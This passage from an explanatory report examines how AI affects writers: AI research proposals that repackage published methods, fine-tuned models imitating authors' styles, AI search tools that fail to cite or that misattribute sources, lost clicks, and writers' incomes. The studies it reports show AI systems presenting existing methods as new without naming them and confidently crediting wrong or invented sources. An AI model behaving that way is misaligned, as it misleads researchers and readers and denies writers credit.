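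Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) received scores of 4 or 5 that the source authors confirmed. Another six received those scores, but the researchers could not reach the source authors. Including them would bring the total to 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original. Confirmed cases made up 5 of the 14 showcase examples (about 36%) and 7 of the 36 new proposals (about 19%).

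One of the showcase proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", set out a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. Each step corresponded to a step in a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Expert reviewers in the project that produced the proposal had not spotted the match, probably because their job was to judge whether the proposal was novel and feasible, and it looked novel.

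One weakness of this design is that people told to find plagiarism tend to find it. In four cases, the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. They were a useful check, but they also had some reason to see their own work in a similar proposal. More importantly, nobody read human-written proposals with the same suspicion. Researchers also rediscover and repackage each other's methods, so the 24% can't show that AI is worse than human researchers.

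It is also unclear how the borrowed ideas got into the proposals. The system that wrote the 36 new proposals began by searching for relevant papers and passing them to Claude. Some of the sources may have been in the prompt, in which case Claude could easily have cited them. Gupta and Pruthi asked models to cite as they wrote, but the models typically named a few well-known papers.

#### Can software find the source?

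Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. When Claude or GPT-4o had both documents side by side, each recognised the plagiarism about 89% of the time. The rate fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o when the model had to find the original through an academic search engine, which suggests that the hard part is finding the right paper among millions. On a subset of 36, the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar found none of the originals.

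*AgentRxiv* (2025) presents a system of AI agents that write papers. It reports running the abstracts of the system's best papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found nothing, and describes this check as a first pass. Given how badly such tools did on deliberate plagiarism, the result is weak evidence that the agents didn't borrow ideas.

#### Do newer systems borrow less?

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, suggest that this kind of reuse may be a problem mainly in simpler systems. They tested five systems that work in several stages, for example by having one AI agent challenge another's ideas. Experts gave the two best systems an average of 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. The worst, which only drafted and then criticised its own work, averaged 2.17.

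Each average comes from only six ratings, and nobody searched for sources. The experts rated how novel each proposal seemed, the same question reviewers had answered when they missed the copy of Lin's method. The scores show that newer systems can produce proposals that look original to specialists, but well-disguised borrowing would look original to them too.

Unlike the other studies, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI work with human work. An automated judge measured how much of each AI research proposal, and of each real paper from 2026, had already been stated in an earlier paper. The human papers repeated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the AI proposals did. The researchers don't conclude that the AI proposals were more original, because the human papers include sequels by the same research group, and a group that continues and cites its own work takes no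 credit from others. The judge may also miss ideas that a model has thoroughly reworded, as the software in Gupta and Pruthi's test often did.

The studies show that AI systems sometimes give researchers an existing method as if it were new, without naming its source. They don't establish how often today's systems do this, or whether people do it less often.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* describes how such an idea could then enter the scholarly record without anyone lying. A researcher asks a chatbot whether a result is already known, the chatbot replies that its search didn't find the result, and the researcher announces it as new. The paper argues that outsiders cannot tell a model's own reasoning from recall while companies keep their training data private. This is a real obstacle for minor results, which could already be in an obscure paper or in another language, but less of one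 for a famous open problem, since specialists would very likely have heard of an earlier solution.

### Imitating a style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well AI models and trained writers imitate living and recent authors. The study used 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The 28 human writers were nearly all graduates or students of leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Humans and models got the same detailed description of a passage's content and wrote up to 450 words in the author's style.

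The 28 MFA-trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then read pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The writers never judged their own work.

In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They report the results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage over the human one.

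| Readers and question | AI with instructions and samples | AI fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closer style | 0.16 (AI chosen about 29% of the time) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained, better writing | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closer style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, better writing | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. MFA-trained readers picked the fine-tuned AI for style 74% of the time, so its odds were 74 to 26, or about 2.85. The odds for the human passage were 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 8. So these readers chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. (The percentages for the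 fine-tuned models are the researchers' own. Those in the middle column come from running the same sum backwards.)

Fine-tuning reversed the MFA-trained readers' verdict on both style and quality. General readers, who had seen no difference in style and had leaned towards the AI on quality, now clearly preferred the AI on both. They rarely agreed about individual passages, though, so their preference shows up only as a tendency across many judgments. Readers preferred the AI's style for 29 of the 30 authors and its writing for 28. The amount of text available for fine-tuning made little difference, so within the range tested, having published little did not protect an author.

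The AI beat other imitators, but nobody compared it with the authors themselves. It also had help with content, since the prompt specified what should happen in each passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the output as non-verbatim. But in later experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned models produced long copied passages, so some of the winning passages may have sounded like the author partly because they contained the author's phrases.

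A 450-word passage, about a page and a half of a novel, can test voice but not whether a model can sustain a plot or a character for 300 pages. The researchers acknowledge that the models they used could not do that unaided. They estimate that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text costs between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, or about 0.3% of what the study's human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The estimate leaves out the labour of turning the raw text into a coherent book, which could be most of the work.

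The fine-tuned models' imitations were also hard to recognise as AI. The detector Pangram flagged only 3% of them, compared with 97% of the passages written from instructions and samples. The study of Amazon novels used a later version of Pangram. If that version also misses such passages, some books written with fine-tuned models are in the study's "no AI text" group.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared human and AI writing again in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (January 2026). Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62% afterwards, while 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing both before and after. The study has the same design and the same numbers of expert writers and imitated authors as the 2025 study, so its expert results look more like a further analysis of one experiment than an independent replication.

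It adds the judges' reasons. Lay judges mostly praised passages for being clear, well organised and easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives, but still often chose the AI passages. In interviews with 21 of the writers after they learned this, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. They wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure of AI use. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' Amazon sample carried such a disclosure.

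## Do AI search tools name their sources, and do readers follow?

Retrieval makes it possible for AI search tools to credit writers. The tools that rely on it include chatbots that search the web, Perplexity (a search engine built around AI answers) and Google's AI Overviews (summaries that appear on some results pages, usually above the links). Any of them can still leave a writer's name out of an answer, and a writer who is named may not get any visitors as a result.

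### From the question to the link

Suppose a reader asks, "When did the Orrin ferry stop running, and what became of the ferryman?"

1. The system decides whether to search. If it answers from what the model learned in training, it has no page to cite.
2. It writes search queries and fetches some of the results. A travel site that copied Venn's post may rank above the post itself, and then the system may never see the original.
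3. The model writes an answer. It might take the date from a local museum's page and the logbook from Venn, and use nothing from the other pages.
4. The system attaches links to some of its claims. The date may get one and the logbook none.
5. The screen shows the links, or some of them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, note that a phone may show no sources for an AI Overview until the reader taps "Show more".
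6. The link has a label, which may name the website and leave out the writer.

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured what happens between the second step and the fourth. They call the difference the attribution gap:

attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited

If a system visits ten pages about the ferry and cites five, the gap is five pages. Venn's post could be one of the five uncited pages, even if the system got the logbook from it.

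The researchers took 13,929 answers from LMArena, a website where people ask two models the same question and compare the answers. Eleven search-enabled models from three families produced the answers in March and April 2025. They threw out invented citations before counting.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Visited no page | 24% | 34% | 2% |
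| Cited no page | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

30% of the answers cited nothing. Gemini produced about a sixth of all the answers but more than half of the uncited ones. Without Gemini, 17% cited nothing. The data came from the companies' developer APIs, so Google's own app may have shown links that are missing here.

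Strauss and colleagues doubt GPT-4o's seemingly perfect record of citing every page it visits. About 7% of the addresses it cited were missing from its log of visited pages, and they suspect that OpenAI discloses only part of the log. A system that read ten pages, cited five and reported visiting only those five would appear to cite every page it read.

The measure can also overcount uncredited use, because Strauss and colleagues treat every page in the log as a page the model used. They assume the company has already removed irrelevant ones. If the system fetched Venn's post and took nothing from it, she has no complaint. To tell whether a model used a page or only fetched it, researchers would need something like the changed-date test by Abbas and colleagues.

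Comparing different models on identical questions gives better evidence. For each additional page visited, models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on which one was used. Most of that difference must therefore come from how companies build their products, and they could presumably choose to cite more.

Requests about games and creative writing got no citation 40% of the time, which is hard to interpret because people who ask for a limerick don't expect sources.

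Newer products still get the first step wrong. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test in which *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, although reporters had already published the news.

### Credit to a copy, and credit for words nobody wrote

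Writers can lose credit even when an AI search tool includes a link. The tool may link to someone who copied the work, or cite the right writer for a claim she never made.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for the first two problems, and CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the results. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into every tool, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

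The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. DeepSeek named the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3's link led to an error page in 154 of 200 tests.

Some of the errors credited a copy instead of the original. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, yet for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts its paid version cited copies that other sites had republished under licence. The free version cited an unofficial copy once. A licensed copy usually keeps the reporter's byline, so the *Tribune* loses a visit but the reporter may still get some recognition. When the copy is unlicensed, like the travel site's version of Venn's post, the writer can lose both the visit and the recognition.

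The test was harder than normal use, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. The researchers also tried each excerpt only once per tool. But the test didn't ask for the reporter's name, so a chatbot could get full marks without crediting the writer.

Later that year the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied AI answers to ordinary news questions. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini had significant problems in 76%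 of its answers, more than twice the rate of the others, largely because of its sourcing. The assistants had improved somewhat since a BBC test earlier in 2025.

The 31% figure combines failures that a writer would see very differently. The BBC/EBU team's toolkit, published with the study, lists them separately. They include invented sources or links, unverifiable claims about sources, and wrong credit for republished articles.

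The products have changed since those tests. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) has the best recent figures on claims credited to sources that don't contain them. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 popular searches, saved the AI Overviews that appeared, split them into 98,020 claims, and checked each claim against the pages the overview cited.

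The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In 4.1% of cases, about 4,000 claims, a cited page conflicted with the claim. For the other 7.0%, the researchers couldn't find the claim in the text they retrieved. Some of those claims may have been in a part of the page that their software didn't capture, so the 4.1% figure is more certain. The researchers also found that a website's credibility was largely independent of the accuracy of the claims that cited it.

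A link beside a false claim can harm a writer more than no link. If an overview wrongly says that the ferryman drowned in 1951 and cites Venn, a reader who spots the error will blame her. CJR quotes a BBC report that found audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites the BBC, even when the answer is wrong.

Errors inside quotation marks matter more, because the marks present the words as the writer's own. Whether a quotation is exact depends partly on how the system produces it. Creative Commons explains that Claude's Citations feature copies quoted text directly from the source, while the small open models from the company Pleias generate the quotation themselves, so the system cannot fully guarantee a match. None of these studies gives a separate rate for invented quotations, so the 4.1% is only a rough guide to how often AI search attributes invented words to a writer.

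### Do readers click?

A correct link brings a writer readers only if people follow it. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center studied whether people do, using browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 these adults visited Google results pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

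These figures can't show that the overviews caused the drop. Google tends to show overviews for questions, and someone who only wants to know the year a ferry closed might not click anything with or without one. The difference persisted when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search, but they couldn't adjust for what people wanted. They also identified which searches had produced an overview by rerunning them all in April, so they may have misclassified some.

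Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. They recruited the participants in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension left the results page unchanged. For another it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

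About 42% of searches triggered an overview, or would have without the extension. The other searches were a check, because the extension had nothing to remove, so the two groups should have behaved alike.

| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google would show an overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| | Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
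| Google would show no overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | Searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

The overviews reduced clicks by 0.23 per search, or 38%. The small differences in the lower half of the table could be due to chance. People in the two groups searched about equally often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Averaged over all searches, including the 58% without an overview, the loss was about 0.1 clicks per search, or roughly 16% of the visits Google would otherwise have sent.

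When the overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time, clicks were 0.32 with it and 0.60 without. When it was lower down, clicks were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without. Moving overviews down the page might therefore restore most of the lost visits, but Google chooses their position and may put them lower for searches where people would have clicked anyway.

A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their searches. Those who kept using it clicked on far fewer outside sites, but Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because so many participants dropped out or found ways around the requirement.

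In a later summary of the research, Agarwal and Sen report that overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and that the citations inside them produced about 8% of all clicks. So even a writer whom Google cites will usually get most of her visitors from the ordinary list of results, where the overview has already reduced clicks.

#### The effect on Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the loss in visits to Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but didn't make them standard in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers therefore compared visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles, many of whose readers are American, with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. Each comparison used about half a million matched articles.

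Their method allows for changes that affected all languages. The average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. The average German article fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. English articles thus kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, so English traffic fell by about 5.5% more than German traffic did. The French comparison gives 4.8%. Counting the whole 15.7% as the effect of AI would have made it look about three times as large. (The October 2026 version of the paper has these figures, and other papers still cite an earlier version that put the loss at about 15%.)

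Wikipedia's 5% loss is consistent with the 38% figure because the 38% covers only searches with an overview, while the 5% averages over all search visits, including those from countries and search engines without the feature. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that the experiment recruited relatively active users. Wikipedia may also lose less traffic than other sites because Google ranks it highly and cites it often.

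Some sites may even gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to research on Reddit, where the numbers of comments and commenters rose after its pages began to appear in the overviews. They suggest this happened because overviews often cite Reddit, although it seldom ranks among the top ordinary search results. A site in that position can gain a good deal of exposure without losing many visits.

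Publishers' traffic figures look much worse, but they also reflect other causes. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews only arrived in the last year of that period. The Review also cites an estimate by SparkToro, a market research company, that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. That figure includes searches that showed no AI answer.

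### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Google replies that overviews help people find useful pages and that the visitors who do click are of higher quality. This could be true even if fewer people click. Someone who has read a summary and still wants Venn's full post is probably more interested than someone who only wanted the date.

If clicks fall from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, though, each remaining click has to be worth about 60% more for websites to break even. Agarwal and Sen checked two signs of quality, how long people stayed on a site and how often they left it straight away, and found no difference in either between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. They didn't report whether visitors bought or subscribed to anything, so the claim could still hold for some sites.

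On 1 December 2026, Google began to show website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reports that Google said these features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Google also said that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than from Google search overall.

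Two people checked Google's statement against real sites on the same day. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that the click-through rate from AI features on ten sites was less than half the rate from web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, writes that the statement was untrue of most of the sites he examined, and that click-through rates fell on most of them even as they appeared more often in AI features. He warns that his sites aren't a fair sample. Neither check refutes Google, because its statement could be true even if half of all such sites did worse.

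The larger problem is that a writer can have a high click rate and still lose readers. Suppose Venn's blog used to appear in 1,000 search results a month and got 20 clicks, a rate of 2%. After overviews arrive, the same 1,000 appearances bring only 10 clicks, but overviews also cite her 200 times and bring 6 more. Her rate from AI features is now 3%, higher than her rate from search overall, but she has lost a fifth of her visitors. The new reports show the 3% but can't show how many clicks she would have had without the overviews, so the experiment and the Wikipedia comparison are better evidence on this question.

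### Whose work gets cited

AI search tools tend to cite a small group of websites often and many others rarely. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) summarises Yang's analysis of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The three companies favoured different sources, but citations from each were concentrated on a small group.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that the tools cited a few sites often and many others only once or twice. Among the 25 most-cited sites, academic publishers and research sites received 14.6% of the citations, and social media such as Reddit and YouTube received 8.8%. News outlets were almost absent from the top 25.

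These counts are of websites, so they are less informative about writers than they seem. Each Reddit citation adds to a large platform's total, but a user wrote the words, usually under a pseudonym. A citation to a scholarly publisher leads to a paper with named authors. A historian's own blog would be among the many sites that are rarely cited, and might get one link and then none for months.

Ranking well in ordinary search doesn't guarantee a citation either. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search. Google might therefore cite a little-known writer whose page few people would have scrolled down to find, but it can also pass over a writer on the first page. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that AI search tools retrieve quite different sources, so a writer cited by one won't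 necessarily be cited by another.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns novelists or poets. The Tow Center and the EBU tested AI tools on news, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied an encyclopedia, and the browsing studies don't separate literary websites from the rest. The results probably apply best to people who publish information on open web pages, such as reporters, bloggers and historians. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic once AI Overviews arrived, but one closure can't show how common such losses are.

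A novelist depends less on page visits. A chatbot might lose her a sale by revealing the ending of her book, or gain her one by recommending it by name, but a count of clicks would include neither.

### Leaving the summaries

Until 2026, websites had only partial ways to refuse. They could use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away, but the file has no legal force. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that it shouldn't have been able to read. CJR notes that a chatbot could have found the text elsewhere, such as in a publication that quoted it.

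Blocking can also remove a site from ordinary search. Microsoft's Copilot uses the same crawler as its search engine, Bing, so a site that blocks Copilot also disappears from Bing. None of the 20 publishers in the test had blocked that crawler.

Google faced a similar complaint about AI Overviews, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted on it in June 2026. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features while staying in ordinary search, and may not lower a site's ranking for using this option. The rules cover training and fine-tuning as well as retrieval. They define a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so they would protect Venn as well as the *Guardian*.

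The CMA also requires Google to give publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI features, and to take reasonable steps to attribute that material clearly and accurately. The CMA says attribution should let readers check claims and help publishers sustain the value of their brands, neither of which requires Google to name the reporter.

Google extended its new opt-out to websites worldwide on 31 August. The details come from Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of reporting by the trade publication Digiday. For now, one switch covers all of Google's AI search features, so a site can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Controls for individual pages are due by March 2027. Several publishers had asked the CMA for a separate switch for each feature, but it saw no convincing case for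 finer controls.

Few publishers seem to have used the switch by November. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" until they could see how many clicks they would lose. Google's new click reports came out two days before the CMA's deadline of 3 December.

The best available estimate of how many clicks a site loses by opting out of Google's AI features comes from one website that did so as a test, described in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026). Clicks on the site's ordinary listings may have risen, which would offset some of the loss. A single site can't establish a typical figure, and the result may depend on how often Google had been citing it.

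Google has begun to place its Top Stories carousel, a row of links to current news, inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, notes that a news site that leaves the overviews may lose its place in the carousel too. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing, so some may no longer have the choice.

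A site that opts out of AI overviews shouldn't expect to recover the 38% of clicks they take away. Agarwal and Sen got that figure by removing overviews altogether, which a website owner can't do. If Venn opts out, people who ask about the Orrin ferry will still see an overview above her link, written from other people's pages. She would lose the few clicks that the citation brought, and most of the original loss would remain. Opting out would put pressure on Google only if enough sites with similar information left together to make the answers worse. For a subject that only one person has researched, a single writer might be enough, provided that nobody has copied her.

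An opt-out doesn't cover copies of a writer's work on other sites. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT still cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Venn could remove her blog from every AI system that honours such requests and still find her ferryman in their answers, with a link to the travel site.

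## Have writers lost income because of AI?

Lost visits are only one way AI could cost a writer money. Suppose Marta Venn earns a little money in three ways: museums pay her to write leaflets, she sells a self-published book about abandoned ferries, and her blog carries advertisements. A museum could have a chatbot write its next leaflet. Two hundred AI-written ferry books could appear next to hers on Amazon. People who read about the ferryman in an AI answer might never open her blog.

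Perfect credit would help with some of her losses more than others. If the chatbot named Venn under every sentence of the leaflet, she would still lose the museum's fee. If every rival ferry book thanked her on its first page, she might gain a few readers, but the books would still compete with hers for the same buyers. Credit can help the blog most, because a link under her name can bring visitors, but it recovers only part of the loss. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks by 38% even though they linked to their sources. That experiment and the Wikipedia study counted visits, not earnings, so most of the evidence about money concerns commissions and book sales.

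### What writers report about their income

Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income.

Some of that lost income came from work other than novels. About 90% of the novelists publish through traditional publishing houses, and Collett explains that most authors can't live on their novels alone. They rely on work such as copywriting and translation, which she says is rapidly drying up. The median UK author earned £7,000 in 2022, so losing one regular copywriting client could matter more to a novelist than a year of poor book sales.

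*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) also lists competition from AI-generated books and AI imitations sold under real authors' names. Some novelists had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. These novelists have been given credit they shouldn't have, and they need their names removed from the books.

In January 2026 the Society of Authors and four other British creators' organisations published *Brave New World?*, a report calling for regulation of AI companies. According to Publishers Weekly, 43% of literary translators in the report said AI had lowered their earnings, and 36% reported cancelled or redirected commissions. Among authors, 86% reported lower earnings.

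The translators' figures are probably two years older than the report. Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators* reproduces the results of a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, which match the report's 43% and 36% for translators and its figures for illustrators. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release from one of the report's co-publishers, confirms that the report draws on its members' earlier surveys.

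The 2024 survey had 787 replies. The Society has 12,500 members, and non-members could also take part, so at most about 6% of members replied. Theatre Full Stop doesn't give the number of translators among the respondents. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 8% of translators had used generative AI because a publisher or client asked them to, so some commissions changed rather than disappeared.

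The 86% is harder to interpret. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's summary of the report, gives a total of about 10,000 creators across all the professions, and Publishers Weekly gives no number for authors. (In the 2024 survey, 86% was the share who worried about AI imitating their style, voice or likeness, which is a different question.) It would be surprising if authors in general had suffered twice as often as translators, because AI could do translators' work early and fairly well. Without the wording of the question and the number of authors who answered it, the figure is weak evidence.

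A more careful question produced a much lower number in Australia. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, mostly writers, in November and December 2024. They asked whether respondents had lost job opportunities to generative AI, and allowed for doubt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Certainly | 7% |
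| Possibly | 18% |
| Unsure | 23% |
| Unlikely | 31% |
| Definitely not | 21% |

Only 1% were certain that someone had asked them to accept a lower rate on the assumption that they would use AI, but 70% thought it at least possible that AI would threaten their current income in future. If the survey had offered only yes or no, some of the 41% who were unsure would probably have said they had lost work. Much of the gap between Australia's 7% and Cambridge's 39% may therefore come from the wording of the questions. The Cambridge figure also covers any loss of income, and those novelists answered a few months later.

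#### Who answers, and what they can know

All of these surveys relied on volunteers, and people who have lost work have more reason to fill in a form about AI. For example, if 200 of a society's 1,000 translators have lost income, and 20% of those 200 reply but only 5% of the other 800 do, the society will receive 40 replies from each group. Half of the respondents will have lost income, compared with one in five of all members.

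If Collett had chosen her 258 novelists at random, the 39% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. Self-selection adds a further error, which nobody can calculate or correct for because the real response rates for each group are unknown. The Australian team offered three $200 prizes, which may have attracted a few people with no grievance. The Society of Authors, like its partners in the 2026 report, was campaigning for new rules at the time. That may have affected who replied, though it doesn't make the figures false.

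Respondents also have trouble identifying the cause of lost income. A museum that stops ordering leaflets seldom explains why. It may have switched to a chatbot, lost its grant or found a cheaper historian. A writer who has read a lot about AI might wrongly blame it, while another might never learn that she lost work to it. The 23% of Australian respondents who answered "unsure" probably could not tell.

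Writers' incomes were also falling before chatbots could have had any effect. The University of Glasgow's *Future of UK's writing profession is under threat* (2022), published a week after ChatGPT's release, reports that the share of UK authors who earned their whole income from writing fell from 40% in 2006 to 19% in 2022. An author's loss of earnings in 2024 may be part of that earlier decline.

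The surveys are still good evidence that some writers have lost money to AI, since a translator whose publisher sends her machine output to edit knows that a machine did the translating. In a survey of 806 freelancers and small-agency workers in summer 2025, reported by Publishers Weekly (2025), nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work, but 21% of advanced AI users said demand had risen.

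### Commissions on freelance platforms

Freelancing platforms record every job that clients post, so their data don't overrepresent writers who feel aggrieved. Economists still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes demand.

Demirci and colleagues compared work that AI can easily automate, such as writing and coding, with work that needs more manual effort. According to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), job posts for automatable work fell by 21% relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a 30% fall for writing alone.

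The 30% fall in writing posts is relative to manual posts. The figure would be the same if writing posts fell by 30% while manual posts held steady, or if writing posts fell by 9% while manual posts rose by 30%, but writers' income depends on which of these happened.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers instead of job posts and found much smaller losses. According to the same review, freelancers in writing occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release.

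Both results can be right, because freelancers who lose their usual work can look for something else. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers bid on fewer jobs and changed the kinds they applied for, and some left the platform. Someone who moves from blog posts to video scripts might lose only a little income even if demand for blog posts collapses. The 5% is also a short-term figure from when chatbots were much weaker.

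In research also described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In fields where AI made human skill more useful, such as machine-learning programming, experienced freelancers gained work while beginners lost it. If the same holds for writers, the small jobs that help newcomers build a reputation may be the first to disappear.

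#### The newest figures

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares the work clients post on Upwork, a large freelancing platform, with what people do in ChatGPT, using data up to June 2026. Chin, Kala and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork.

The "content writing" category includes blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for this work fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Over the next year, their share of all posts on the platform fell from 1.84% to 1.27%, a drop of almost a third. The share for professional and business writing fell from 0.51% to 0.41%.

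Meanwhile, people were using ChatGPT for this kind of work. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled conversations, and professional and business writing another 10.2%.

Chin and colleagues stress that there is no simple pattern of substitution, which is fair for Upwork as a whole. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fitted the pattern expected if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers. But 14 others lost share although they were less common on ChatGPT than on Upwork, so something besides direct use of ChatGPT must also affect the numbers. The figures for content writing, however, look very much like substitution.

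A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer posts if the platform is growing, and Chin and colleagues don't report what content writers earned. Both companies also have a financial interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells the tool and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring people.

#### Work that AI takes, and work nobody would have paid for

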